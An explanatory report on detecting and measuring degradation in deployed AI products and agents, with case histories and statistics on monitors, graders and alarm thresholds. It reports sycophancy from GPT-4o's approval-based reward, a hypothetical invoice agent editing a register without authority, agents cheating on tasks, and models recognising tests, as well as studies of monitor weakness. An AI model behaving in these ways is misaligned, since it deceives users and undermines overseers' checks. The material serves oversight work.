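On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had not really missed the drawback, as they had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort on most tasks, but waits were much shorter and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to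 find, but most people kept the default, and the company restored high effort on 7 April.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the reasons for each edit remain available. On 26 March, engineers changed the program to clear old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, so that old sessions would be cheaper and faster to resume. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its approach, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

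Anthropic did not catch this bug through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, or use by its own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which few tests would imitate, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. When they later gave two Claude models the faulty code and related code to review, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew where the fault was, and the trial doesn't show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on sound code.

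On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool uses and, usually, at most 100 in a final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While looking into complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

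Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever Claude Code's instructions change, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version. The last step seems especially useful, because employees can't notice faults in a version they don't use.

### The GPT-4o update that agreed too much

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users reported that ChatGPT now praised almost any idea and even supported delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy.

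OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made its model more sycophantic. In one stage of training, a program scores the model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

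Before release, the update did well on automated tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

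The A/B test was a particularly weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward came from. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test even if its answers are no better. People may also like each flattering answer when they read it and only later realise that ChatGPT agrees with everything.

OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was in wide use. By Sunday 27 April, staff had concluded from usage data and feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

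OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B results look good, and began adding tests for sycophancy. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected few people to notice the difference.

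### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X. In three incidents in 2025, the fault was in its standing instructions, called the system prompt, or in the code that supplied them, rather than in the underlying model.

In February, users found an instruction in xAI's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could see it because xAI left the prompt public. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

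At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt to require a particular response on a political topic. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI acknowledged that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that users discovered the fault and that xAI did not explain why it had missed the change. According to The Decoder, the company promised to make its reviews stricter, publish its prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

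Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to related code brought back old instructions that made Grok prone to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. It published antisemitic remarks. xAI staff saw bad responses the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before they disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In the apology quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI thanked the X users whose feedback had helped to identify the abuse.

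Publishing a prompt helped in February, but it works only if the published text matches everything the model receives. In July, the old instructions reached the model through other code.

### Later cases at OpenAI

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had got worse, but OpenAI had seen no sign of this in its own use or its main product figures. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a week-long investigation found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. Codex also did worse when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, which was happening in more sessions. A bug also made it switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

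That investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (Fitch, 2026) describes a change that altered the settings passed to programs that Codex started on a user's computer. The change was first released on 1 October 2025, produced no obvious error messages, and affected only the public version on some computers. Fitch, an outside developer, reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the release.

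After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that it was overfamiliar. Staff checked for verbal tics and found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this rise to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. Staff first connected the habit with its cause by breaking the count down by personality. The habit was mostly harmless, but no failing test had pointed to it, and a more dangerous one could spread in the same way.

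In August 2026, some ChatGPT subscribers who had selected GPT-5.6 received answers from a smaller model, GPT-5.5-mini. One user on OpenAI's forum posted a network log in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that listed both the model requested and the different model that answered. Another user, in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026), gave the exact time of a request on 23 August and said that no notice had appeared. According to a user's post, *August 26 Update*, OpenAI acknowledged that the fault had affected about 3% of turns in the Pro and Thinking modes and said it had fixed it. If the smaller model scored 30 points lower, using it for 3% of turns would reduce the average score by only 0.9 points.

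### Users' criticism and the companies' replies

Many Claude Code users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic replied that it had fully documented the causes and fixed them, and it reset all subscribers' usage limits.

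Users also suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it has said publicly that it does not degrade its models on purpose. The memory bug is poor evidence of secret saving because it probably used more computing power, by making the servers reprocess text they would otherwise have cached. The lower effort setting is harder to judge. Anthropic announced it inside the program and said it was mainly meant to reduce long waits, but also that it helped users stay within their usage limits. Saving computing power could also have been a motive, but nothing published settles whether it was.

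Some critics wanted better notice of changes. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) thought it deceptive to change a system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. O'Reilly (2026), however, recommended Anthropic's account as a model of how to tell developers about quality problems. The programmer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update "relatively thin", but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) he welcomed the longer, more detailed one.

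### What complaints can detect

Users work with far more tasks, settings and computers than any test suite covers, and they use the whole product, including its harness and routing. They also notice qualities that nobody thought to measure. But how soon a company acts on their complaints seems to depend on how obvious the fault is.

| Fault | What changed | Time until the company fixed or began to reverse it |
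|---|---|---|
| Grok's old instructions, 2025 | Instructions | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, 2025 | Model | 4 days |
| Claude Code's length limit, 2026 | Instructions | 4 days |
| Claude Code's memory bug, 2026 | Harness software | 15 days |
| Claude's misrouted requests, 2025 | Routing | 30 days |
| Claude Code's lower effort, 2026 | Default setting | 34 days |

Anybody could see that Grok's posts were offensive, while a programmer could only notice a change in Claude Code by remembering how it used to work. The length limit was subtle too, but Anthropic was already investigating when it introduced the limit.

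Privacy rules can slow the search for a fault's cause. Anthropic restricts engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but in 2025 it also kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. A feedback button partly solves this problem, because people who use it choose to share an example. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI also linked each report to the hardware that had handled the conversation. Companies could also have software count warning signs, such as Thai characters in answers to English questions, without showing anybody the text.

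User complaints alone are unreliable evidence that a product has got worse. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, considered Anthropic's August 2025 fault notable because complaints about falling quality often turn out to be unfounded. The forum post *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* acknowledges that its claim is a subjective impression without solid evidence. Users' habits also change. Tibo found that people were connecting Codex to more outside tools over time, and recommended simpler setups for better results.

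Company-wide figures can also hide a rise in complaints from a small group of users. Suppose a product has a million users, one in 1,000 of them complains in a normal week, and a fault makes the people it affects ten times as likely to complain. If the fault affects 0.8% of users, total complaints rise from 1,000 to 1,072, which the company could easily attribute to a new release or a popular post. If it affects 16%, they rise to 2,440. But if the company knows which servers handled each complaining user's requests, even the smaller fault is obvious, because complaints from users on the affected servers rise from 8 to 80.

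Records such as the August 2026 network logs are stronger evidence than impressions because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answers. Stella Laurenzo also worked from records, analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool uses. She found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited code towards editing first. According to InfoQ, the symptoms match Anthropic's account, but that account does not confirm every claim in her audit. Such an audit also may not distinguish a change in Claude from a change in the work people gave it.

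Measurements from outside can also be hard to compare. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% fall in Claude's code quality. Anthropic's account gives only one figure, the 3% drop on one evaluation, and that concerned only the length limit. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. Those tests compare two models and the results hardly differ, so they provide little evidence of whether Claude Code had declined.

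Many uses of AI produce no complaints. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that a person working with Claude Code sees a drop in quality and can correct it, but in an automated process the damage may not appear until several tasks later. If the bank's complaints system starts to mark urgent letters as routine, the customers who wrote them will only know that nobody has replied.

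## How are changes in the behaviour of AI agents and text generators measured?

When an automated process gets worse and nobody complains, the organisation has to measure the decline itself. This is simple in principle for the bank's loan model, which gives one of two answers, and the borrower eventually repays or doesn't. A program that writes replies to customers is harder to assess. Two correct replies can share almost no words, and a single reply can give the correct fee but leave out the deadline and sound rude. Staff therefore need separate scores for accuracy, completeness and tone, because one overall error rate would not show which of these had changed.

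Many text systems look up documents before answering, and Naveed and colleagues explain that teams have to assess the search and the writing separately. If a bank's chatbot quotes last year's overdraft fee, it may have found an old leaflet, or it may have found the current one and misread it. Deleting the old leaflet would fix only the first fault.

Agents add another difficulty because they work in many steps. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, treat the whole run as the unit of behaviour, rather than any single output. Each output becomes the next step's input, so small changes in reliability add up. If a task takes 20 steps, any mistake ruins it, and each step works 98.9% of the time, the agent completes 0.989²⁰, or about 80%, of its tasks. If the figure for each step falls to 98.4%, it completes only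 about 72%. Half a percentage point is very hard to detect in single steps, while eight points in completed tasks is much easier. (Real agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the true relation is looser.)

### A correct payment with a bad trace

A success rate for whole tasks can still leave out much of what an agent did. The bank's invoice agent, for example, is allowed to read invoices, purchase orders and the supplier register, and to pay up to $500. It is not allowed to edit the register, and it must ask a clerk if two records conflict. One night it leaves this trace.

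| Step | Action | Result | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open invoice 3107 | $480 for cleaning | Needed |
| 2 | Search purchase orders | A matching order for $480 | Needed |
| 3 to 7 | Repeat the same search five times | The same order each time | Wasteful |
| 8 | Look up the supplier's bank account | It differs from the one on the invoice | Needed, but the agent should now ask a clerk |
| 9 | Change the register to match the invoice | Register updated | Unauthorised |
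| 10 | Pay $480 | Payment accepted | Right amount, unchecked account |
| 11 | Write "Invoice 3107 paid" | Message sent | True |

The supplier had in fact changed banks, so the right company received the right amount on time, and a check of the result alone would count the run as a success. But if a fraudster had sent a false invoice with a new account number, the same steps would have led the agent to pay the fraudster.

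Two simple rules would have caught both problems without anybody having to judge the quality of the work. One raises an alert whenever the agent edits the register, and the other counts identical tool calls within a run. Both rules require the register and the other tools to log what the agent does, because its closing message is accurate but mentions neither problem.

Cheating can also inflate test scores. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) summarises a pilot assessment of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to the summary, 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. At that rate, an agent that appears to complete 50% of such tasks would complete only 42% without cheating. A new version could therefore score higher just because it cheats more often.

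### What software can count

Software can track several signals. Naveed and colleagues list task completion, step efficiency, valid tool use, running time and cost among the properties to monitor in agents. The table applies these and a few others to the bank's invoice agent and customer-reply program.

| Signal | How to count it | A worrying cause of a change | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
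| Completed tasks | Share of invoices that the accounts show as paid | The agent skips difficult invoices | More invoices need a clerk's decision |
| Refusals | Share of requests that the model declines | A new safety filter blocks ordinary work | More people ask for things it should decline |
| Tool choices | Share of runs that use each tool at least once | The agent has stopped checking purchase orders | One new tool replaces two old ones |
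| Number of steps | The median and the longest 5% of runs | Loops, or missing checks | Invoices have more items |
| Cost | Spending per completed task | Repeated searches | The provider raised its prices |
| Meaning of replies | Distance between old and new replies | Replies no longer give reasons | Customers ask about a new product |

It is better to count the runs that use a tool than to count every tool call, because one looping run with 200 searches could change the overall pattern by itself. Average cost has a similar problem. If a normal run costs $0.40 and one run in 100 starts to loop until it has cost $20, the average rises to about $0.60, but the median stays at $0.40. The average shows that spending has risen, but the team can find out why only by looking at the most expensive runs.

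Cost per run can fall while the cost of each completed task rises. At $0.40 a run and 80% success, each completed task costs $0.50. If the cost per run drops to $0.38 but success drops to 72%, each completed task costs about $0.53, before counting staff time spent on the failures.

Counting refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" misses replies that politely change the subject. Whether a higher refusal rate is bad depends on which requests the model refuses, so the bank could keep one fixed set of requests that the model should answer and another that it should decline, and track refusals on each. If refusals rise only on the second set, the model has probably improved.

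A program can measure a shift in meaning by converting each reply into an embedding and comparing old and new replies with a test such as maximum mean discrepancy. This method can detect a change, such as more apologetic replies, even if no particular word has become common. It is a poor check on accuracy because "the fee applies to your account" and "the fee does not apply to your account" may have similar embeddings. If the distance between old and new replies grows, somebody has to read a sample to find out what changed.

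### Fixed tasks and real work

These signals show that behaviour has changed, but someone has to grade the work to learn whether it has got worse. The bank could run the same 50 old invoices through the agent every night, in a copy of the accounts where no money moves. Because the invoices never change, a lasting difference in the results must come from the agent, its tools or the model behind it. But fixed tasks go out of date, and they become less informative as agents improve. An agent that already completes 49 of the 50 can complete only one more, so the test can't detect a large gain in ability.

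Staff can also grade a random sample of the agent's real work. This covers the invoices suppliers send now, including kinds nobody thought to put in the test. Grading takes much longer, and two people may disagree about the same reply.

The two measures are most useful together. If results fall on both the fixed tasks and the real work, the system has probably changed. If they fall only on the real work, the invoices may have become harder, or the fixed tasks may not include whatever the agent now gets wrong.

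Either way, the bank needs enough runs to tell a real decline from chance. Suppose the success rate falls from 80% to 72%. With 100 runs in each period, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it normally varies by chance, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 100) = 0.060.

The fall of 0.08 is then about 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 18% of the time. With 1,000 runs in each period, the standard error is 0.019, so the same fall is about 4.2 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 10,000 times.

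| Runs in each period | Fall in standard errors | Chance of detecting a real fall of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | About 26% |
| 440 | 2.8 | About 80% |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | About 99% |

Repeating the same tasks is an easy way to get more runs, but it provides less information about the agent's work in general than running new tasks. Suppose an agent completes half of all invoices every time and the other half 60% of the time, for an average of 80%. If staff choose 50 invoices at random and run each one 20 times, they get 1,000 runs. As an estimate of success on all invoices, those runs are only about as precise as single runs of 174 different invoices, because the 50 may include too many easy ones. Using the same 50 in both periods removes this source of error from the comparison, but the result then applies only to those 50.

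### Grading by another model

People may have time to grade only a few hundred replies a month, so teams often have another language model grade the rest. The grading model receives the customer's letter, the reply and a list of criteria, such as whether the fee is correct, and returns a pass or a fail for each. It can also read an agent's trace. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them.

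A grading model makes mistakes, and the mistakes affect the measured trend. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of good answers that the grader passes, and f the share of bad answers that it wrongly passes. Then

measured success rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

| Situation | True success rate (p) | Good answers passed (s) | Bad answers passed (f) | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
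| At approval | 80% | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| The agent gets worse | 72% | 95% | 10% | 71% |
| The agent gets worse and the grader more lenient | 72% | 95% | 34% | 78% |
| Only the grader changes, becoming stricter | 80% | 86% | 10% | 71% |

A more lenient grader can hide the whole decline, and a stricter one can produce a false decline of the same size. Either change could happen without the bank knowing. The grader is usually a hosted model too, so its provider may replace the version that a general model name refers to. A colleague may also reword the grading criteria.

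The bank can guard against this in several ways:

1. Pin the grader to a dated version, keep its criteria and settings fixed, and record all three with every score.
2. Keep a few hundred answers that people have already graded, and have the model grade them again every week. The answers stay the same, so a shift in the marks beyond normal variation must come from the grader.
3. Before the provider retires the pinned version, run the old and new graders on the same answers, then regrade the baseline with the new one.
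4. Have people grade a fresh random sample of recent answers every month, without seeing the model's marks.

The monthly sample is necessary because the stored answers contain only old kinds of mistake. If a new version of the reply program starts to invent plausible reference numbers, a grader that catches every mistake in the stored set may still pass every reply that contains one.

The sample also has to be fairly large. Among 200 recent answers with an 80% success rate, only 40 will be bad. If the grader wrongly passes four of those, the estimate of f is 10%, but the true figure could be from about 3% to 24%. Human standards can change as well, so it helps to mix some old answers into each month's batch and check that people still give them the same marks.

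Once the bank has good estimates of s and f, it can correct the measured rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

In the table's second row, this gives (0.712 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.72, the true rate.

The bank has to measure these error rates itself because there is little published evidence. Naveed and colleagues found that evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mainly from non-academic sources and vendors' claims. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated monitoring with human checks as an open question.

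A monitor that looks for rare, serious actions can mislead in the same way as a grader. According to URIBurner's summary, monitors caught more than 80% of the bad behaviour in artificial scenarios. Suppose a company's agents take 50 unauthorised actions a month and its monitor catches 80%, or 40. If the agents later take 100 a month and the catch rate falls to 40%, the monitor still catches 40, and a chart of alerts shows no change.

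A monitor's catch rate could realistically fall over time. AISI reported on 2 December 2026 that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on its tests of models before release. A company that relies on such a monitor should therefore measure its catch rate regularly with staged examples.

### Change within a run and change between versions

An agent's behaviour can change during a single long task as well as when someone updates it. A team that mistakes the first kind of change for the second may roll back a version that was not at fault.

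Suppose the invoice agent works through each night's queue in one long session. It checks the purchase order for 90% of the first 50 invoices and 75% of the later ones. In March, a fifth of all invoices come after the fiftieth in the queue, so the overall rate is 87%. By June the queues are longer, half of the invoices come after the fiftieth, and the rate falls to 82.5%. The longer queues explain the drop. The bank also installed a new version in May, but both versions behave identically at each stage of the queue.

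Memory can cause a third kind of change. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps information between sessions is not the same system from week to week, even if nobody has declared a change. The invoice agent might store a note that a certain supplier's invoices are always correct, and then stop checking them. The following comparisons can separate the causes.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
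|---|---|
| Early and late steps in the same runs | Change within a run |
| The same version with an empty memory and with its current memory | The effect of what the agent has stored |
| Old and new versions on the same tasks, both starting with an empty memory | Change between versions |

The last comparison needs long tasks as well as short ones, because a fault in a new version may appear only late in a session, as Claude Code's memory bug did.

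There is little direct evidence on how often agents change during long use. The figures in *Agent Drift* (2026) come from a simulation of 847 workflows. The paper counts an agent as having drifted when its stability score falls below 0.85. The median agent drifted after 73 interactions, and the middle half of agents drifted after 52 to 114. The score fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions over the first 100 interactions, and by 0.19 points per 50 between the 300th and 400th. By 500 interactions, 53.2% of simulated financial analysis systems had drifted, as had 39.7% of compliance monitoring systems and 31.8% of enterprise automation systems.

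These numbers depend on the rules of the simulation. If the score starts at 1 and falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions, it falls below 0.85 after about 94 interactions, so the early onset mostly follows from the simulated rate of decline. The paper is useful for deciding what to look for, such as whether decline speeds up in long sessions, but a bank should not rely on it to schedule a restart after 73 interactions.

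Stella Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code sessions is better evidence that an agent's behaviour can change over weeks, because it used records of real work. However, it covers only one group's use of one product.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing and evaluation and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that behaviour is repeatable and that test evidence stays current. They argue that agents weaken all eight. An agent may choose its own sources and tools while running, and people may add more agents after certification, so the system in use may differ from the one that passed the tests. Richard and colleagues don't measure how often this leads to failures. They recommend measuring how much results vary from run to run, setting new baselines while the system is in use, and giving test evidence an expiry date. For the bank's agent, test evidence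 could expire after three months or at the next change to its model, tools or permissions, whichever comes first.

### When a model recognises a test

These comparisons all rely on an agent behaving the same way in tests as in use. But a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. That possibility weakens any comparison between behaviour in use and a baseline from testing.

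For example, the invoice agent might ask a clerk about 98% of conflicting records in tests but only 90% in use. That gap may have existed from the first day, but the bank might conclude that the agent has changed since approval. Comparing this month's real work with the first month's would show whether anything has changed since launch, but people would still need to grade the first month's work.

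The problem also came up in March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the sensitivity of its alignment assessment, a set of tests for whether the model behaves as its developer intends. METR thought the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

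### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's newer models. It assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company said the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating.

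Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It bases this judgement on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It expects its safeguards to prevent much of the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Inside the company, automated systems review what models have done, and other measures, such as isolated computing environments, block some actions in advance. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its case because it may be more common than the company believes.

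METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

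Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's evidence without testing its monitors. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

If a monitor could easily miss a rise in risk, a lack of alarms is weak evidence that the risk hasn't risen, though doubt about detection is not itself evidence that it has. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that risk has risen, and the monitor never gives false alarms. If the monitor would detect a rise 90% of the time, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would detect a rise only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%.

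A safeguard can fail unnoticed for a long time. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in the August report a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, and gave some chemical and biological risks a worse rating as a result. Sending known test cases through each classifier every day would probably reveal such a gap much sooner.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's reason for agreeing may not last. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do enough to cause a catastrophe, someone needs to notice when they can do more. But ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based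 tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that the models score too close to the maximum for the tests to register further gains.

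## When should a monitor raise an alarm, and what follows?

Whatever an organisation measures, it has to choose a limit at which the monitor alerts somebody. Setting the limit low causes many false alarms, but setting it high delays detection and can cause the monitor to miss short-lived problems.

Suppose a harmful change raises one of the bank's daily figures by three standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly how much the figure normally varies from day to day, and the table assumes that this variation follows a bell curve.

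| Limit above normal | False alarms on this measure | Chance of detection on the first day | Average time to detection | Chance of missing a change that lasts two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | One every 44 days | 84% | 1.2 days | 3% |
| 3 standard deviations | One every 2 years | 50% | 2 days | 25% |
| 4 standard deviations | One every 86 years | 16% | 6.3 days | 71% |

Moving the limit improves some columns and worsens others, so the bank needs better evidence to improve them all. If it had four times as many cases a day, the standard deviation would halve and the same change would be six standard deviations. A limit of four standard deviations would then catch the change on the first day 98% of the time. Cumulative sum charts, described earlier, also help by combining evidence from several days.

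### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a bank runs 50 AI systems and tracks 40 measures on each. It tests every measure daily at the 1% level, so each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. That gives 50 × 40 × 0.01 = 20 false alarms a day. If five harmful changes occur each day and the monitors catch four, staff receive 24 alarms, four of which (about 17%) are real.

If each alarm takes two hours to check, 24 alarms take 48 hours, or a full day's work for six people. A team of two could check only eight in a day. If they chose them at random, they would find about 1.3 of the four real problems, so the bank would respond to roughly a quarter of harmful changes even though its monitors detect 80%.

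Checking alarms can be worth the money even when few of them are real. At $200 a check, the bank spends $4,800 a day to find four real changes, or $1,200 for each. That is worth spending if each change would otherwise lead to hundreds of wrong refusals, but too much if the only effect would be a slightly less interesting newsletter.

In practice, measures also tend to move together, so false alarms arrive in bursts, even though the long-run average is still 20 a day. A single broken data feed may set off a dozen alarms at once. Grouping alarms from the same system keeps staff from investigating the same fault repeatedly.

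### Reducing false alarms

The table shows three options for the bank, assuming that a 1% test catches each harmful change 80% of the time and that one of the four harmful changes now caught appears only in a measure the bank would drop.

| Rule | False alarms a day | Harmful changes caught at the first opportunity, out of five | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 measures per system, 1% level | 20 | 4 | 17% |
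| 5 measures per system, 1% level | 2.5 | 3 | 55% |
| 40 measures, Bonferroni correction | 0.05 | About 1 | About 95% |
| 40 measures, alarm only after two days over the limit | 0.2 | 3.2 | 94% |

The Bonferroni correction gives the highest proportion of real alarms but misses most changes on the first day. Here it allows a 5% chance of at least one false alarm per day across 2,000 tests, so each test raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.0025%.

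Waiting for an alarm on a second day looks better for changes that last. The average time to detection rises from 1.25 days to 2.8, which is acceptable for a loan model but perhaps not for a stroke program. The two tests must also use separate data. If the monitor tests the last 30 days of data every morning, consecutive tests share 29 days, so a second alarm adds very little evidence.

The bank should also base its alarm limits on harm. The calculations so far treat every real change as harmful, but with enough data a statistical test will detect shifts that nobody needs to act on. The owner could set the alarm to go off when the model is likely to be making at least 20 extra wrong refusals a week. If the owner wouldn't act on any value of a measure, it should go in a monthly report rather than trigger an alarm.

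General-purpose alarm limits are a poor substitute for limits set for the particular system. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, which offers guidance to smaller medical AI companies, gives the example of an alert when accuracy differs between subgroups by more than 10%. If two groups each had 50 cases and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone would produce a gap of about ten percentage points or more roughly a fifth of the time.

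A customary alarm limit can produce many false alarms when samples are small. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested a limit of 0.2 for the population stability index on daily batches drawn from a fixed set of census records, so every alarm was false. Over 30 simulated days, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 with 100, on about 12 with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. Singh therefore recommends the index only for batches of more than about 200 cases, but that figure depends on the ten bins and 14 variables in the experiment.

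A monitor that raises few alarms may be insensitive to real changes. In the same experiment, maximum mean discrepancy with default settings raised almost no false alarms, but it almost never detected a real shift, even when Singh changed people's ages by 20 years. The detailed tables list identical false-alarm counts with and without the Bonferroni correction, so the experiment doesn't support Singh's conclusion that the correction substantially reduced false alarms.

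### How people respond to too many alarms

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers in 2021 and 2022 for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. At several companies, engineers took turns being on call for a week or two. One said people were "getting bombed" with alerts. Another ignored most alerts, estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and could remember only one in years that had justified getting up at night. Some teams silenced alerts, which could hide real drops in performance.

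Experienced engineers preferred to read and filter the alerts themselves, since even a false alarm could tell them something about the system. New staff found this hard, and one company had them shadow a colleague until they knew the usual patterns. The same company was building a model to hide the kinds of alerts that engineers had rarely acted on. This could save a lot of time, but if tired engineers had been ignoring a useful kind of alert, the model would learn to hide it.

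False alarms can also make a service worse. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier account of the interviews, explains that teams may respond to a false alarm by switching to a simpler fallback model, which gives less accurate answers.

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. For 40%, finding and fixing a problem took at least three days, and sometimes more than a week. Some complained about false alarms and the work of setting thresholds. The survey is good evidence that alert fatigue occurs in many kinds of organisation. It is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because only about a third of participants answered the question about difficulties and the researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn messages and a paid survey site.

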